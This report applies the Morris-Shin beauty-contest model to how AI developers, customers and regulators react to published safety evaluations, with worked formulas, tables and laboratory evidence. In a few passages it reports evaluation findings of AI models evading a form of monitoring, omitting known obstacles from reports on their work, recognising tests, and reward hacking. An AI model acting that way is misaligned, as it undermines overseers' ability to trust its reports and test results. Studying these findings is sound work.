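# How publishing AI safety evaluation results changes what developers do, and whether it helps

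## What gets published about AI safety, and who reacts to it?

A safety evaluation tests how dangerous an AI model is or how well its safeguards work. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, test their own models, and government institutes, universities and private firms also run evaluations. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others measure whether a model tends to misbehave, or how easily a user can get past its safeguards. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made an early case for such testing in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wanted the results to guide a company's decisions about training, release and security, and to keep people outside the company informed.

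People who read published safety results act on them, and a developer that expects this may behave differently. Economists have studied a similar problem in central banking and financial markets, where one announcement reaches every trader at once. The terms introduced below come from their models. Applying them to AI developers is this report's own extension, and they fit some kinds of published result better than others.

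### Three kinds of published result

Developers usually report on their own models in a system card, a long document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, with chapters on training data, internal use, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The blogger thezvi quotes the main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI judged that both models meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own risk framework and the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. Although the developer picks the tests and writes the text, a system card can include unflattering results. OpenAI reported that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading one form of monitoring in some tests, and that both models more often leave out known obstacles when they report on their work.

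Two weeks later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an outside test of the same Astra model. The test, described in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began with network access but no login credentials, and had to recover the stored, scrambled password of an administrator in the company's research domain. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI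 had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do without them, which may differ from what the public versions would do for a customer.

Graded rankings evaluate companies instead of models. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, including dangerous-capability testing, whistleblower protection and military use. It then averaged the grades, which ranged from C+ to F. The institute says competition may reward profit over safety. It wants to counter this by making safety practices comparable and so "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which only works if somebody reacts to the ranking.

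### Who reads the results

Rival developers read evaluation results primarily to see how their competitors are progressing. Shevlane and colleagues worry that a competitor who sees early test results will learn what product is coming and rush out its own, spending less time on safety. Dangerous capabilities also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a rival may learn from a safety test that it is falling behind and cut corners to catch up. But Shevlane and colleagues also want developers to share alarming results with one another, since a warning from one can stop the others from training the same kind of risky system. A developer that knows its rivals are reading therefore has reason to consider what its results reveal, and some hope that they will heed the warning.

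Customers cannot easily check how safe an AI product is before they buy it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sets out a useful framework of who sees which evaluation results and how each group responds, though the framework is stylised and feeds a simulation rather than reporting field evidence. Scores reach customers directly through leaderboards and indirectly through the news. For example, in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the trade publication eWeek told business readers that the grades raise questions about their suppliers' governance, but warned that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs. If customers buy on the basis of scores, a developer gains by raising its score, whether or not the product gets safer.

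Investors strengthen this effect. In the framework of Dave and colleagues, funders look at benchmark scores, market adoption, press coverage and past incidents, and invest more in developers that score well, so a good score brings in capital as well as sales.

Governments can do more than refuse to buy a product. Dave and colleagues note that governments cannot observe a model's capabilities directly, so they rely on public results, incident reports and the press, though they can also compel disclosure by law. If a product alarms them, they may keep it off the market. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 suspended on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026. According to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6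 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could have its capabilities assessed. Britain responded more mildly to Zero Energy. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and its deputy technology chief cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

These reactions may push a developer in different directions. If a model is very good at hacking a test network, a customer or an investor may see a strong product, while an official may see a reason for restrictions. Whether a developer wants a high score on a capability evaluation depends on whose reaction it expects to be strongest.

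### What each side knows

Shevlane and colleagues say that nothing can replace a developer's internal testing, because its researchers know how the model was designed and have deeper access to it than outsiders who can only query it. A developer also knows how customers use its models, what its staff found when they attacked them, and how the business is doing. Much of this never leaves the company. The Future of Life Institute could not grade how much developers invest in protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because developers rarely disclose it. The institute also had to assume that developers' official reports are truthful, because it could not check them.

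Outside evaluators also have some advantages over developers. They can compare several developers' models on the same test, which no developer can do from its in-house results alone. If a developer finds something worrying in its own model, a published comparison could show whether the fault is common to that generation of models. Outside evaluators can also keep the questions secret, so that a high score cannot come from training on the answers. They can bring in expertise too. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design.

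### States, signals and common knowledge

Economists use the term *state*, written θ, for the unknown fact that everyone is trying to learn. Here θ is how much precaution current models need, with higher values meaning longer testing, tighter access or a delayed release.

Nobody sees θ directly. A *signal* is evidence about θ that contains some error. A developer's internal test results are a *private signal*, x, which only that developer has. AISI's Zero Energy result is a *public signal*, y, which every developer has. A fault in a developer's internal tests misleads only that developer, whereas a fault in Zero Energy misleads every reader in the same direction.

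A misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network from the start, which AISI had not intended. Other features of the set-up, such as the absence of human defenders, also made the attack easier. On the other hand, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured. Repeating the test 12 times averages out the luck of single runs but doesn't correct for the router, which was misconfigured in every run. The errors that matter for the theory are the undiscovered ones, whereas readers can allow for this one because AISI found and disclosed it.

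*Precision* measures how small a signal's error tends to be. It equals one divided by the variance, which is the average squared error. The public signal has precision α and the private signal has precision β. A signal with a precision of 1 is typically off by about one point on the scale, while one with a precision of 0.1 has a variance of 10 and is typically off by about 3.2 points.

When AISI publishes a result on its website, it informs developers and also makes the result *common knowledge*. Every developer knows the result, knows that the others know it, knows that they know that it knows, and so on without end. If AISI had instead sent the result to each developer in a confidential letter, each would have the same information, but none could be sure that the others had it. Common knowledge matters little to a developer that cares only about θ, but a great deal to one that is trying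 to guess its rivals' next move.

A developer will make such guesses about its rivals if its best action depends on what they do. Under *strategic complementarity*, a developer gains more from an action the more its rivals take the same action. Delaying a release is a plausible example, because a developer that delays loses fewer customers if its rivals delay too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other well-resourced companies stop at the same time and on verifiable terms, and that no company has promised to go first. We would expect these positions if each company gained much more from a joint pause than from pausing alone. Rushing can also be complementary, since a developer loses the most by holding back when its rivals are rushing.

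### One decision-maker with two signals

It helps to see first what a sensible person does when there are no rivals. Imagine a safety chief who must choose a level of precaution and wants it as close to θ as possible. She has the public signal y and the private signal x, their errors are independent and average out to zero, and she has no other information. She puts a weight w on the public signal and the rest on the private one:

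estimate = wy + (1 − w)x

The average squared error of this estimate is w²/α + (1 − w)²/β. It is smallest when w/α = (1 − w)/β, which gives w = α/(α + β). Her best estimate is therefore

(αy + βx)/(α + β)

with an average squared error of 1/(α + β). Each signal counts in proportion to its precision.

When α = 0.1 and β = 1, the public result is vague and the internal one is fairly good. The public signal then gets 0.1/1.1 of the weight, or 9.1%. If the published result points to a precaution level of 8 and her own tests point to 5, she should settle on about 5.27. The table shows how the level she settles on changes as the public signal improves, with β held at 1.

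| Precision of public signal (α) | Weight on public signal | Estimate when y = 8 and x = 5 | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no public signal) | 0% | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5.27 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 50% | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 80% | 7.40 | 0.20 |

The values in the last column only fall. On average, more information never hurts a lone decision-maker, because she is free to ignore it, and if she chooses to use it, she must expect to do at least as well as before. It can still mislead her in a particular case. If θ is really 5, the published 8 has moved her estimate slightly away from the truth.

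She does have to know how good the signal is. The error formula shows that if she gives the public signal more than twice its proper weight, she does worse than if nobody had published it. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, that threshold is 18.2%, a fairly low weight to give a government test. Shevlane and colleagues list overtrust in evaluations among the limitations of the approach, because it can lead developers to release risky models under a false sense of security.

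The formula also works only if the errors are independent, and with AI models they may well not be. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would look safer than it is, whether the developer or an outsider tested it. Two reassuring results would then be only slightly stronger evidence than one, and the formula would make the safety chief too confident.

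This example has no competitors, so the safety chief uses y only as evidence about θ. A developer that gains from matching its rivals can also use y to help predict what they will do next.

### Where the mapping is loose

The theory assumes that all developers share one state, but a test usually concerns one model, and models can differ enormously. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often models "reward hack", meaning they get a high score by breaking the rules of a task instead of completing it. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google could learn almost nothing about Gemini from OpenAI's low rate.

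One fix is to treat the differences between models as extra error. Suppose a test measures a single model with an error variance of 1, and models scatter around the common level with a variance of 9. The test then measures the common level with an error variance of 10, which is a precision of 0.1, the figure in the example above. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is right. The fix is imperfect because the theory gives every developer the same α, whereas OpenAI learns more about its own model from AISI's test than its rivals learn about theirs.

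The fit is probably best for capability evaluations. Frontier developers train models of broadly similar ability, so if one model can break into a hardened network, its closest competitors have reason to suspect that theirs can too, or soon will. Results from tests of safeguards and of a model's tendency to misbehave depend more on how each developer trained its model, so they are less informative about other developers' models. Company grades fit worst, since a grade for whistleblowing policy or transparency gives little information about θ. A developer may still respond to a bad grade, but mostly because customers, journalists and officials have seen it too.

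## Why would a rational developer give a public score too much weight?

The safety chief in the previous section gave a vague published result 9.1% of the weight because she cared only about how much precaution her models needed. Suppose she also loses something whenever her precaution differs from her rivals'. Her rivals have read the same result and adjusted their plans to it, so she now has a second reason to follow it, which is that it helps her predict what they will do.

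Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much extra weight this second reason justifies. They had central banks and traders in mind, not AI developers. Economists call this type of model a beauty contest, after a newspaper competition that John Maynard Keynes described in 1936. Readers won by picking the faces that most other readers would pick.

### The payoff and the best response

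Each developer i chooses a level of precaution aᵢ, on the same scale as θ, and receives

payoff = −(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

The term (aᵢ − θ)² penalizes developer i for taking more or less precaution than the state θ requires. Lᵢ is the average squared distance between developer i's precaution and everybody else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ across all developers. The *coordination motive*, r, lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight the developer puts on matching the others. At r = 0, the developer is in the same position as the safety chief without rivals. At r = 3/4, matching counts three times as much as getting the precaution right.

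Subtracting L̄ turns matching into a contest in which one developer's gain is another's loss. When there are very many developers, none of them can noticeably shift L̄, so the subtraction doesn't affect what any single developer does. It does matter a great deal for whether publication helps the group, which the next section covers.

To find the best choice, differentiate the payoff with respect to aᵢ and set the result to zero. This gives

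aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + rEᵢ[ā]

Here ā is the average precaution across developers, and Eᵢ is developer i's best estimate given the two signals she has seen. With r = 3/4, she puts a quarter of the weight on her estimate of the state and three quarters on her forecast of what the others will do. If everyone knew θ exactly, everyone would choose θ, so the two aims can conflict only when developers are uncertain about θ.

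### Solving for the weights

Forecasting ā is awkward because the rivals are busy forecasting too. Morris and Shin start with a guess and then check it. Suppose that every developer puts a weight κ on its private signal and the rest on the public one:

aⱼ = κxⱼ + (1 − κ)y

Across very many developers the private errors cancel out, so the average precaution is κθ + (1 − κ)y. Developer i knows y but not θ, so she uses her estimate of θ in its place. Putting this forecast into the best response gives

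aᵢ = (1 − r + rκ)Eᵢ[θ] + r(1 − κ)y

Her estimate of θ is still (αy + βxᵢ)/(α + β), as it was for the lone safety chief. Her private signal therefore ends up with a weight of β(1 − r + rκ)/(α + β). The guess is consistent only if this equals κ, the weight we assumed everyone was using. Solving for κ gives (1 − r)β/(α + (1 − r)β), and so

aᵢ = (αy + (1 − r)βxᵢ)/(α + (1 − r)β)

This is the safety chief's old formula with (1 − r)β in place of β, so a developer that wants to match its rivals acts as if its own tests were less precise than they are. Morris and Shin also prove that the game has no other equilibrium, so the result doesn't depend on having guessed a linear rule.

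Take the earlier example, with α = 0.1 and β = 1, and let r = 3/4. The safety chief now treats her private precision of 1 as if it were 0.25, so the public score's weight rises from 9.1% to 0.1/0.35, or 28.6%. If the published result points to 8 and her own tests point to 5, she chooses 5.86 instead of 5.27.

*Overreaction* means giving the public signal more weight than its precision warrants as evidence about the state. Here the excess is 19.5 percentage points. Morris and Shin stress that overreaction requires no wishful thinking or irrationality. In this example, the safety chief still believes that 5.27 is the best estimate of θ. If she went back to a weight of 9.1% while her rivals stayed at 28.6%, her average squared distance from θ would fall from 1.33 to 0.91, but her average squared distance from the rivals' average would rise from 0.51 to 1.21. At r = 3/4, her loss from the second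 change would be about five times her gain from the first.

The table shows the public signal's weight for other values, with β held at 1.

| Precision of public signal (α) | r = 0 | r = 1/2 | r = 3/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 80% |
| 4 | 80% | 88.9% | 94.1% |

A vague score gains the most weight relative to what its precision justifies. At r = 3/4, its weight more than triples, while the weight on a score four times as precise as the developer's own tests rises only from 80% to 94.1%, because it can't exceed 100%.

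### Guesses about guesses

Morris and Shin give a second derivation that shows where the extra weight comes from. The safety chief's own estimate of θ is 5.27. Her rivals have seen the published 8 but not her private 5. She expects their private tests to point to about 5.27 and expects them to move from there towards 8, so she predicts that their average estimate will be 5.52. She predicts that they, in turn, expect an average estimate of 5.75 from one another, and another round of the same reasoning gives 5.95. Each round gives a number closer to 8, because the public signal is the only evidence that all the developers are sure to have in common.

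Her best choice is a weighted average of this whole series. At r = 3/4, her own estimate of θ gets a quarter of the weight, her forecast of the rivals' estimates gets three quarters as much as that, and each later term gets three quarters as much as the one before it. A stronger coordination motive shifts weight toward the distant rounds, where private evidence has almost no influence.

Developers can be imagined as working out the weight in steps. If one developer's rivals simply estimated θ and gave the public score a weight of 9.1%, her best reply would be to give it 15.3%. If they had also worked this out, her best reply would be 19.5%. Further steps would raise the weight to 22.4% and eventually to 28.6%, where no developer wants to change it. Real people may stop after a step or two of this reasoning.

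Her reply therefore depends on how she thinks her rivals read the score, even if she thinks they read it badly. If she is convinced that they give it 50% of the weight, her best reply is to give it 43.2%, although her view of the score's quality hasn't changed. *Wondering how others interpret it* makes this point more generally, without assuming that everyone knows how the signals arise. The stronger the motive to coordinate, the more people use their signals in the way they suspect others do. A suspicion that others take the public signal too literally can then amplify its influence.

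### Two rivals or two thousand

Morris and Shin assume infinitely many players, whereas the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine developers. The number turns out not to matter if each developer wants to match the average of the others, with the payoff

−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(aᵢ − a₋ᵢ)²

where a₋ᵢ is the others' average. Suppose there are two rivals, both using the weight κ. The errors in their private tests no longer cancel out, so their average precaution is κ times the average of their two private signals, plus (1 − κ)y. Developer i cannot see those errors, though, and has no reason to expect them to be positive or negative. Her best forecast of the rivals' private signals is her own estimate of θ, which makes her forecast of a₋ᵢ equal to κEᵢ[θ] + (1 − κ)y. This is the expression from the case with very many developers, so the same algebra follows and the public score again gets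 28.6%. With few rivals she will miss their average by more, but no change of weights would help her.

Cornand and Heinemann (2010) confirm this for two players in *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information*. They find that when both signals are equally precise, the public one gets a weight of 1/(2 − r), which matches Morris and Shin's formula when α = β.

This result depends partly on the condition that each developer wants to match the others' average. In the original payoff, developers compete over who matches best. With only two developers, each is equally far from the other, so Lᵢ equals L̄ and the coordination motive disappears. With nine, a weaker motive remains, and the public score in the example would get a weight of 25%.

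### Where a coordination motive could come from

The size of r among AI developers depends on who compares them and what follows from the comparison. Customers compare products on sale at the same time, so a developer that tests for three extra months, or whose model refuses more requests, will lose some customers to a rival that does neither. Investors who compare growth rates add to the pressure on an unusually cautious developer to act more like its rivals.

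The payoff above also penalises a developer for being less cautious than its rivals. This is plausible too, because after an accident, officials, journalists and courts can ask why a company skipped a test that all its competitors ran. A company that followed common practice can say so in its defence, even if that practice was wrong.

The downward pull may well be stronger. Suppose that each developer would ideally be slightly less cautious than its rivals, by an amount c, so that it picks up some of their customers. The best response becomes

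aᵢ = (1 − r)Eᵢ[θ] + r(Eᵢ[ā] − c)

The weights on the two signals don't change, but every developer's precaution falls by rc/(1 − r), which is 1.5 points when r = 3/4 and c = 0.5. The fall is larger than the half point by which each developer wanted to be below the others, because each lowers its precaution further in response to the rest. A fear of being the only cautious company can therefore cause two separate problems: too little precaution on average and too much sensitivity to published scores.

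The value of r probably differs between decisions. It should be high for release dates and usage restrictions, which customers notice at once. Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional statements about pausing, described earlier, suggest that it is also high for halting development, although such all-or-nothing decisions need a different model. The value may also change over time. Morris and Shin mention a 2001 suggestion by the economist Paul Krugman that firms were starting to copy the hair-trigger behaviour of financial investors in their own investment decisions. In Morris and Shin's model, that would be a rise in r, which is sensible for each firm but wasteful for the group.

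### When matching doesn't pay

For precautions that outsiders cannot see, r may be close to zero. For example, customers cannot punish a company for spending more or less than its rivals on protecting its model weights if the company never publishes the figure. A developer making that decision has little reason to treat a published score as anything but evidence, and should give it a weight of 9.1%.

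The coordination motive can also be negative, meaning that a developer gains from doing the opposite of its rivals. A company that sells itself as the safe choice stands out most when its rivals are careless, and one that can rely on its rivals' published safety research has less need to fund its own. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes*. In a standard example, firms choose how much to produce for a shared market, and each wants to produce less when the others produce more.

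Morris and Shin show that with strategic substitutes people overreact to their private signals. They want to act differently from everyone else, and the public signal is a poor guide for doing that. The formula gives the same result when r is negative. In the running example, the public score's weight drops from 9.1% to 6.3% at r = −1/2, and to 4.8% at r = −1. Developers would then give a warning from a government test less weight than it deserves.

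Delaying a release was the earlier example of a complementary action, but rivals' delays could make a developer either more or less willing to delay. When rivals delay, a developer loses less by waiting but also gains more by releasing, since it has the market to itself for a while. Which effect is larger could differ between companies. A market leader mostly has customers to lose and may be happy to wait if everyone waits, while a challenger may see its rivals' delay as a chance to win customers. In that case, a single r for the whole industry would be a poor approximation.

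### What people do in the laboratory

The theory predicts specific weights, and economists can test it by paying people to play the game. Cornand and Heinemann recruited 288 participants, mostly students, for sessions in Strasbourg in 2008 and 2009. In each round, a computer paired them at random and drew a hidden number θ between 50 and 450. Each participant saw a private hint and a hint shared with their partner, both within 10 of θ, and then chose a number. They lost money according to the squared distance of their number from θ and from their partner's choice. The experimenters could choose r by changing the sizes of the two penalties.

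Because the hints were equally precise, a participant who cared only about θ should have given each half the weight. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) reports the averages from the second half of the rounds, including six sessions at r = 0.75 that were not in the 2010 paper. The table shows them as weights on the shared hint.

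| Coordination motive (r) | Equilibrium prediction | Prediction with two steps of reasoning | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49.4% |
| 0.25 | 57.1% | 56.3% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 56.0% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 68.8% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 75.8% |

As predicted, participants leaned more on the shared hint as coordination became more important, and without a coordination motive they weighted the hints almost perfectly. But the shift was only about a third to a half of the predicted size, and at r = 0.25 it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the 2010 data for r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, play didn't move towards the equilibrium over the rounds. In the last row, where participants were rewarded only for matching their partner, any shared rule for using the common hint would have been an equilibrium, so the 100% is the value that the prediction approaches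 as r rises to 1. Participants still gave their private hints a quarter of the weight, which could only make matching harder.

Cornand and Heinemann's main explanation is that people reason for a limited number of steps. A level-1 player only estimates θ. A level-2 player realises that the partner has also seen the shared hint and so gives it extra weight, but overlooks that the partner is making the same adjustment. The average weights observed were mostly at or below the level-2 weight. If AI developers reasoned this way, the public score in the running example would get a weight of at most about 15.3%, and the overreaction would be at most roughly a third of the predicted size.

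Individual participants differed widely from these averages. At r = 0.75, about half of them were at level 1, at level 2 or in between. Another 24% gave the shared hint more weight than they would in equilibrium, and half of those ignored their private hint almost entirely. In an industry with nine developers, such differences may not average out, so the industry's behaviour could depend on how the head of the largest company reasons.

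Besides limited reasoning, participants made a second error: they underestimated how much a shared hint reveals about what other people think. In some sessions, the experimenters asked them early on to predict their partner's estimate of θ, a task that involves no strategy. The correct weight on the shared hint is 75%, since the partner has certainly seen it and has not seen the participant's private one, but participants gave it 57%. When Cornand and Heinemann added this error to a model of otherwise unlimited reasoning, it accounted for only part of the gap between equilibrium and observed play, so they concluded that both this error and limited reasoning contributed.

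Practice made some difference. Participants who had already played the pure matching game with both hints gave the shared hint 58.5% of the weight in the early rounds at r = 0.5. Those who had played it with only one hint, either shared or private, gave it 52.1%, although the gap later narrowed and was no longer statistically significant. Developers may well reason further than students do in 90 minutes, because they have watched one another for years, employ people to do it, and have far more at stake than the average €24 a participant took home. But a developer has to guess how much its rivals care about matching, whereas the experimenters told the students the payoffs.

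Attention may matter as well as reasoning. Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand studied a version of the game in which players also choose how closely to attend to each source. The motive to coordinate then leads players to attend more closely to public disclosures and, having done so, to give them more weight. Both effects appeared in the laboratory but were weaker than predicted.

People sometimes give public signals more weight than the theory predicts. Cornand and Baeriswyl (2014), in *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest*, varied the precision of the public signal, with 108 participants in groups of six who each tried to match the average of the other five. When the task was only to estimate θ, participants gave the least precise public signal 36% of the weight, although it deserved about 10%, and the most precise one 72%, although it deserved 90%. They responded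 to differences in precision, but too little. When they also had to match one another, they gave the imprecise signal more weight than even the equilibrium predicts. Developers who barely think about their rivals could therefore still give an imprecise safety score too much weight, because they overestimate how informative it is.

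## When does a more precise public score leave everyone worse off?

Developers that overreact to a published score still learn something from it. They are worse off with the score only if the error it spreads through the industry outweighs what they learn, and economists disagree about how often that happens.

### The error that everybody shares

Morris and Shin measure welfare by the average payoff of the players, divided by 1 − r to put it on a convenient scale. Gains and losses in the matching contest cancel out, which leaves the average of −(aᵢ − θ)², so the group does well when each developer's precaution is close to what the state requires. In equilibrium, expected welfare is

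−(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))²

This is the negative of the safety chief's average squared error, w²/α + (1 − w)²/β, with w set to the equilibrium weight. The table shows the two parts of the error for β = 1 and r = 3/4.

| Precision of public score (α) | Squared error from the score | Squared error from private tests | Total | Total if the score got its proper weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
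| 0 (no score) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

With the vague score of the running example (α = 0.1), developers halve the error from their own tests but take on an error of 0.82 from the score, so their total error is a third higher than if nobody had published anything. Every developer expects to do worse, because they are all in the same position and none can expect to win the matching contest. They would all gain from agreeing to give the score only 9.1% of the weight, but the agreement would not hold, because each developer would do best by giving it 15.3% if the others kept to 9.1%.

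The first section showed that a lone decision-maker who gives a public signal more than twice its proper weight does worse than she would without it. The equilibrium weight is more than twice the proper weight exactly when α is below (2r − 1)β. At r = 3/4 this threshold is half the private precision, so the total in the table returns to 1.00 when α = 0.5.

Whether a slight improvement to an existing score helps is a different question. Morris and Shin show that more public precision lowers welfare when

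α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

At r = 3/4 the right-hand side is 1/8, so the error rises until α reaches 0.125, then falls, returning to its starting value at α = 0.5. In this model, an evaluator's best choice is always to publish either nothing or the most precise result it can. Here, it should publish nothing if its best possible test has a precision of 0.4, but publish its best result if it can reach 0.6.

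Better private tests, by contrast, always raise welfare in this model. If a developer doubles the precision of its own tests, the precision a public score needs to be worth publishing also doubles. Morris and Shin suggest as a rule of thumb that when the private sector is well informed, officials should not publish information unless it is very precise.

### How wide is the danger zone?

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information: Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, accepted the model but disputed many readers' view that it was an argument against openness at central banks. Extra public precision does harm only if r is above 1/2, meaning that players care more about matching each other than about getting the state right. The public signal must also be less than one eighth as precise as a single player's private signal. That limit applies when r is 3/4,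 and it is stricter at other values of r. If r is 5/8 or 7/8, for example, the public signal must be less than one tenth as precise as the private one.

Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any one trader does. He proposed equal precision as a cautious benchmark, and at equal precision publishing is always better than not publishing. He also pointed out that some public information always exists, so having none isn't an option. This matters a good deal for AI, because developers already share plenty of information from leaderboards, system cards and press reports. Suppose that these sources together have a precision of 0.1 in the running example. Developers then already have the error of 1.33, and a new, independent score with a precision of only 0.06 would make them slightly better off.

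In their reply, Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) conceded both of Svensson's points but noted that the hurdle is high when r is close to 1. The next table, again with β = 1, shows that the damage can be severe even when only a narrow range of improvements in precision is harmful.

| Coordination motive (r) | More precision does harm while α is below | Largest squared error | α needed to beat silence |
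| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | never | 1.00 | any |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 2.78 | 0.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 5.26 | 0.9 |

At r = 0.95, making a score more precise does harm only while its precision is below 0.045. But a score at that level would leave developers with five times the error they would have had without it, and its precision would have to rise twentyfold before publishing it was better than publishing nothing. Svensson's fraction of one eighth describes where added precision does harm, but it gives little indication of how large the error is or how precise a score must be to be worth publishing.

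The reply also drops the assumption that public and private errors are independent. In its example, two players and a central bank are all exposed to the same flawed conventional wisdom. The bank can publish its best estimate, which partly relies on that conventional wisdom, or a cruder reading that doesn't. When the conventional wisdom enters the bank's source at full strength, the best estimate has half the variance of the crude reading. Yet with r at 1/2, the players' average squared error is 0.389 if the bank publishes its best estimate and 0.347 if it publishes the crude reading. Svensson preferred to assume that the conventional wisdom enters at half strength, as it would if the bank simply averaged what the players know. In that case the best estimate does much better, with an error of 0.20. Publishing nothing would give an error of 0.50, so the example is about which signal to publish,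 not whether to publish one.

For AI, the example suggests that outside evaluators are more useful when they work differently from developers. An evaluator that adopts the benchmarks and methods every laboratory uses may become more accurate but still add less information, because it will miss the same problems the laboratories miss.

These numbers hold only if developers reason their way to the equilibrium, which the students in the laboratory experiments did not. A developer that reasons only two steps ahead gives the score less than twice its proper weight, whatever the values of r and α, so publishing a score to such developers is always better than publishing nothing. In the running example, their error would be 0.95 instead of 1.33. Another mistake in the experiments had the opposite effect. Even when they had no reason to match anyone, Cornand and Baeriswyl's participants trusted the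 vaguest public signal so much that their weights imply an error more than 50% larger than without it, so a vague score can do harm even when developers have no motive to coordinate.

### Do developers know more than the evaluators?

Svensson's benchmark of equal precision may not suit AI, because an outside evaluator usually knows less about a model than the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators often have only black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers. They rarely if ever see its training data, its internals or its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers).

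*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that outside evaluations would be more reliable and raise fewer false alarms if evaluators had more time, deeper access and could see developers' internal results. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, more direct access to non-public information than outside evaluators had previously received. In the model's terms, such access raises α and may move a score out of the danger zone.

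But θ concerns current models in general, and a developer can know its own model well without knowing θ. Suppose a developer measures its own model with an error variance of 0.1 and an outsider measures the same model with a variance of 1. As a measure of that model's danger, the outsider's test is one tenth as precise, which is inside the danger zone if r is 3/4. Now suppose models vary around the common level with a variance of 9, as in the first section. As evidence about the common level, the developer's test has a variance of 9.1 and the outsider's has a variance of 10, so the two are almost equally good. If the outsider tests nine comparable models and publishes the average, the variance falls to 1.1, which makes the average about eight times as precise as any one developer's test.

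These figures are invented, but they suggest which scores are most likely to do harm. These are imprecise scores for something developers already know well from their own work, used in decisions where customers compare developers. One example would be a grade for resistance to misuse that is based on a few days of black-box testing and affects release dates. A capability test that AISI runs on several companies' models would probably not do this harm. Saying more would require measuring α, β and r in the AI industry, and r is especially hard to observe.

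A publisher may not know how good the developers' private information is. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) gives such a publisher a reason to lean towards openness, because it shows that more precise public information always raises worst-case welfare in the beauty contest. When precisions are fixed, the worst case is that developers have almost no private information, and a more precise public score always helps people who have nothing else to go on. However, *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that if players choose how much private information to gather, harm becomes possible even when r is below 1/2.

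### When matching is worth something

So far, developers have competed to match one another, and matching has been worth nothing to the group. Under the other payoff from the previous section, each developer loses something by being far from the average of the others. The vague score still gets 28.6% of the weight, but with many developers, publishing it now helps rather than harms, because it reduces the distance between developers and that distance now counts as a loss to the group. At r = 3/4, the average loss falls from 1.00 without the score to 0.71 with it. An observer who saw only what developers did could not tell which of the two payoffs they had, and so could not tell whether the score was helping.

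Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, worked out the general rule. They compare the coordination that players want, which is r, with the coordination that society would want them to have, which can be written r*. Society's figure depends on how much it minds two kinds of error. Errors in the public signal push everyone off course together, while errors in private signals scatter people around the average. Angeletos and Pavan show that

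r* = 1 − (cost of a unit of shared error)/(cost of a unit of scattered error)

If both do equal harm, r* is 0, which is Morris and Shin's case. If scatter does four times as much harm, r* is 3/4. The socially optimal weight on the public signal is α/(α + (1 − r*)β), the usual formula with r* in place of r.

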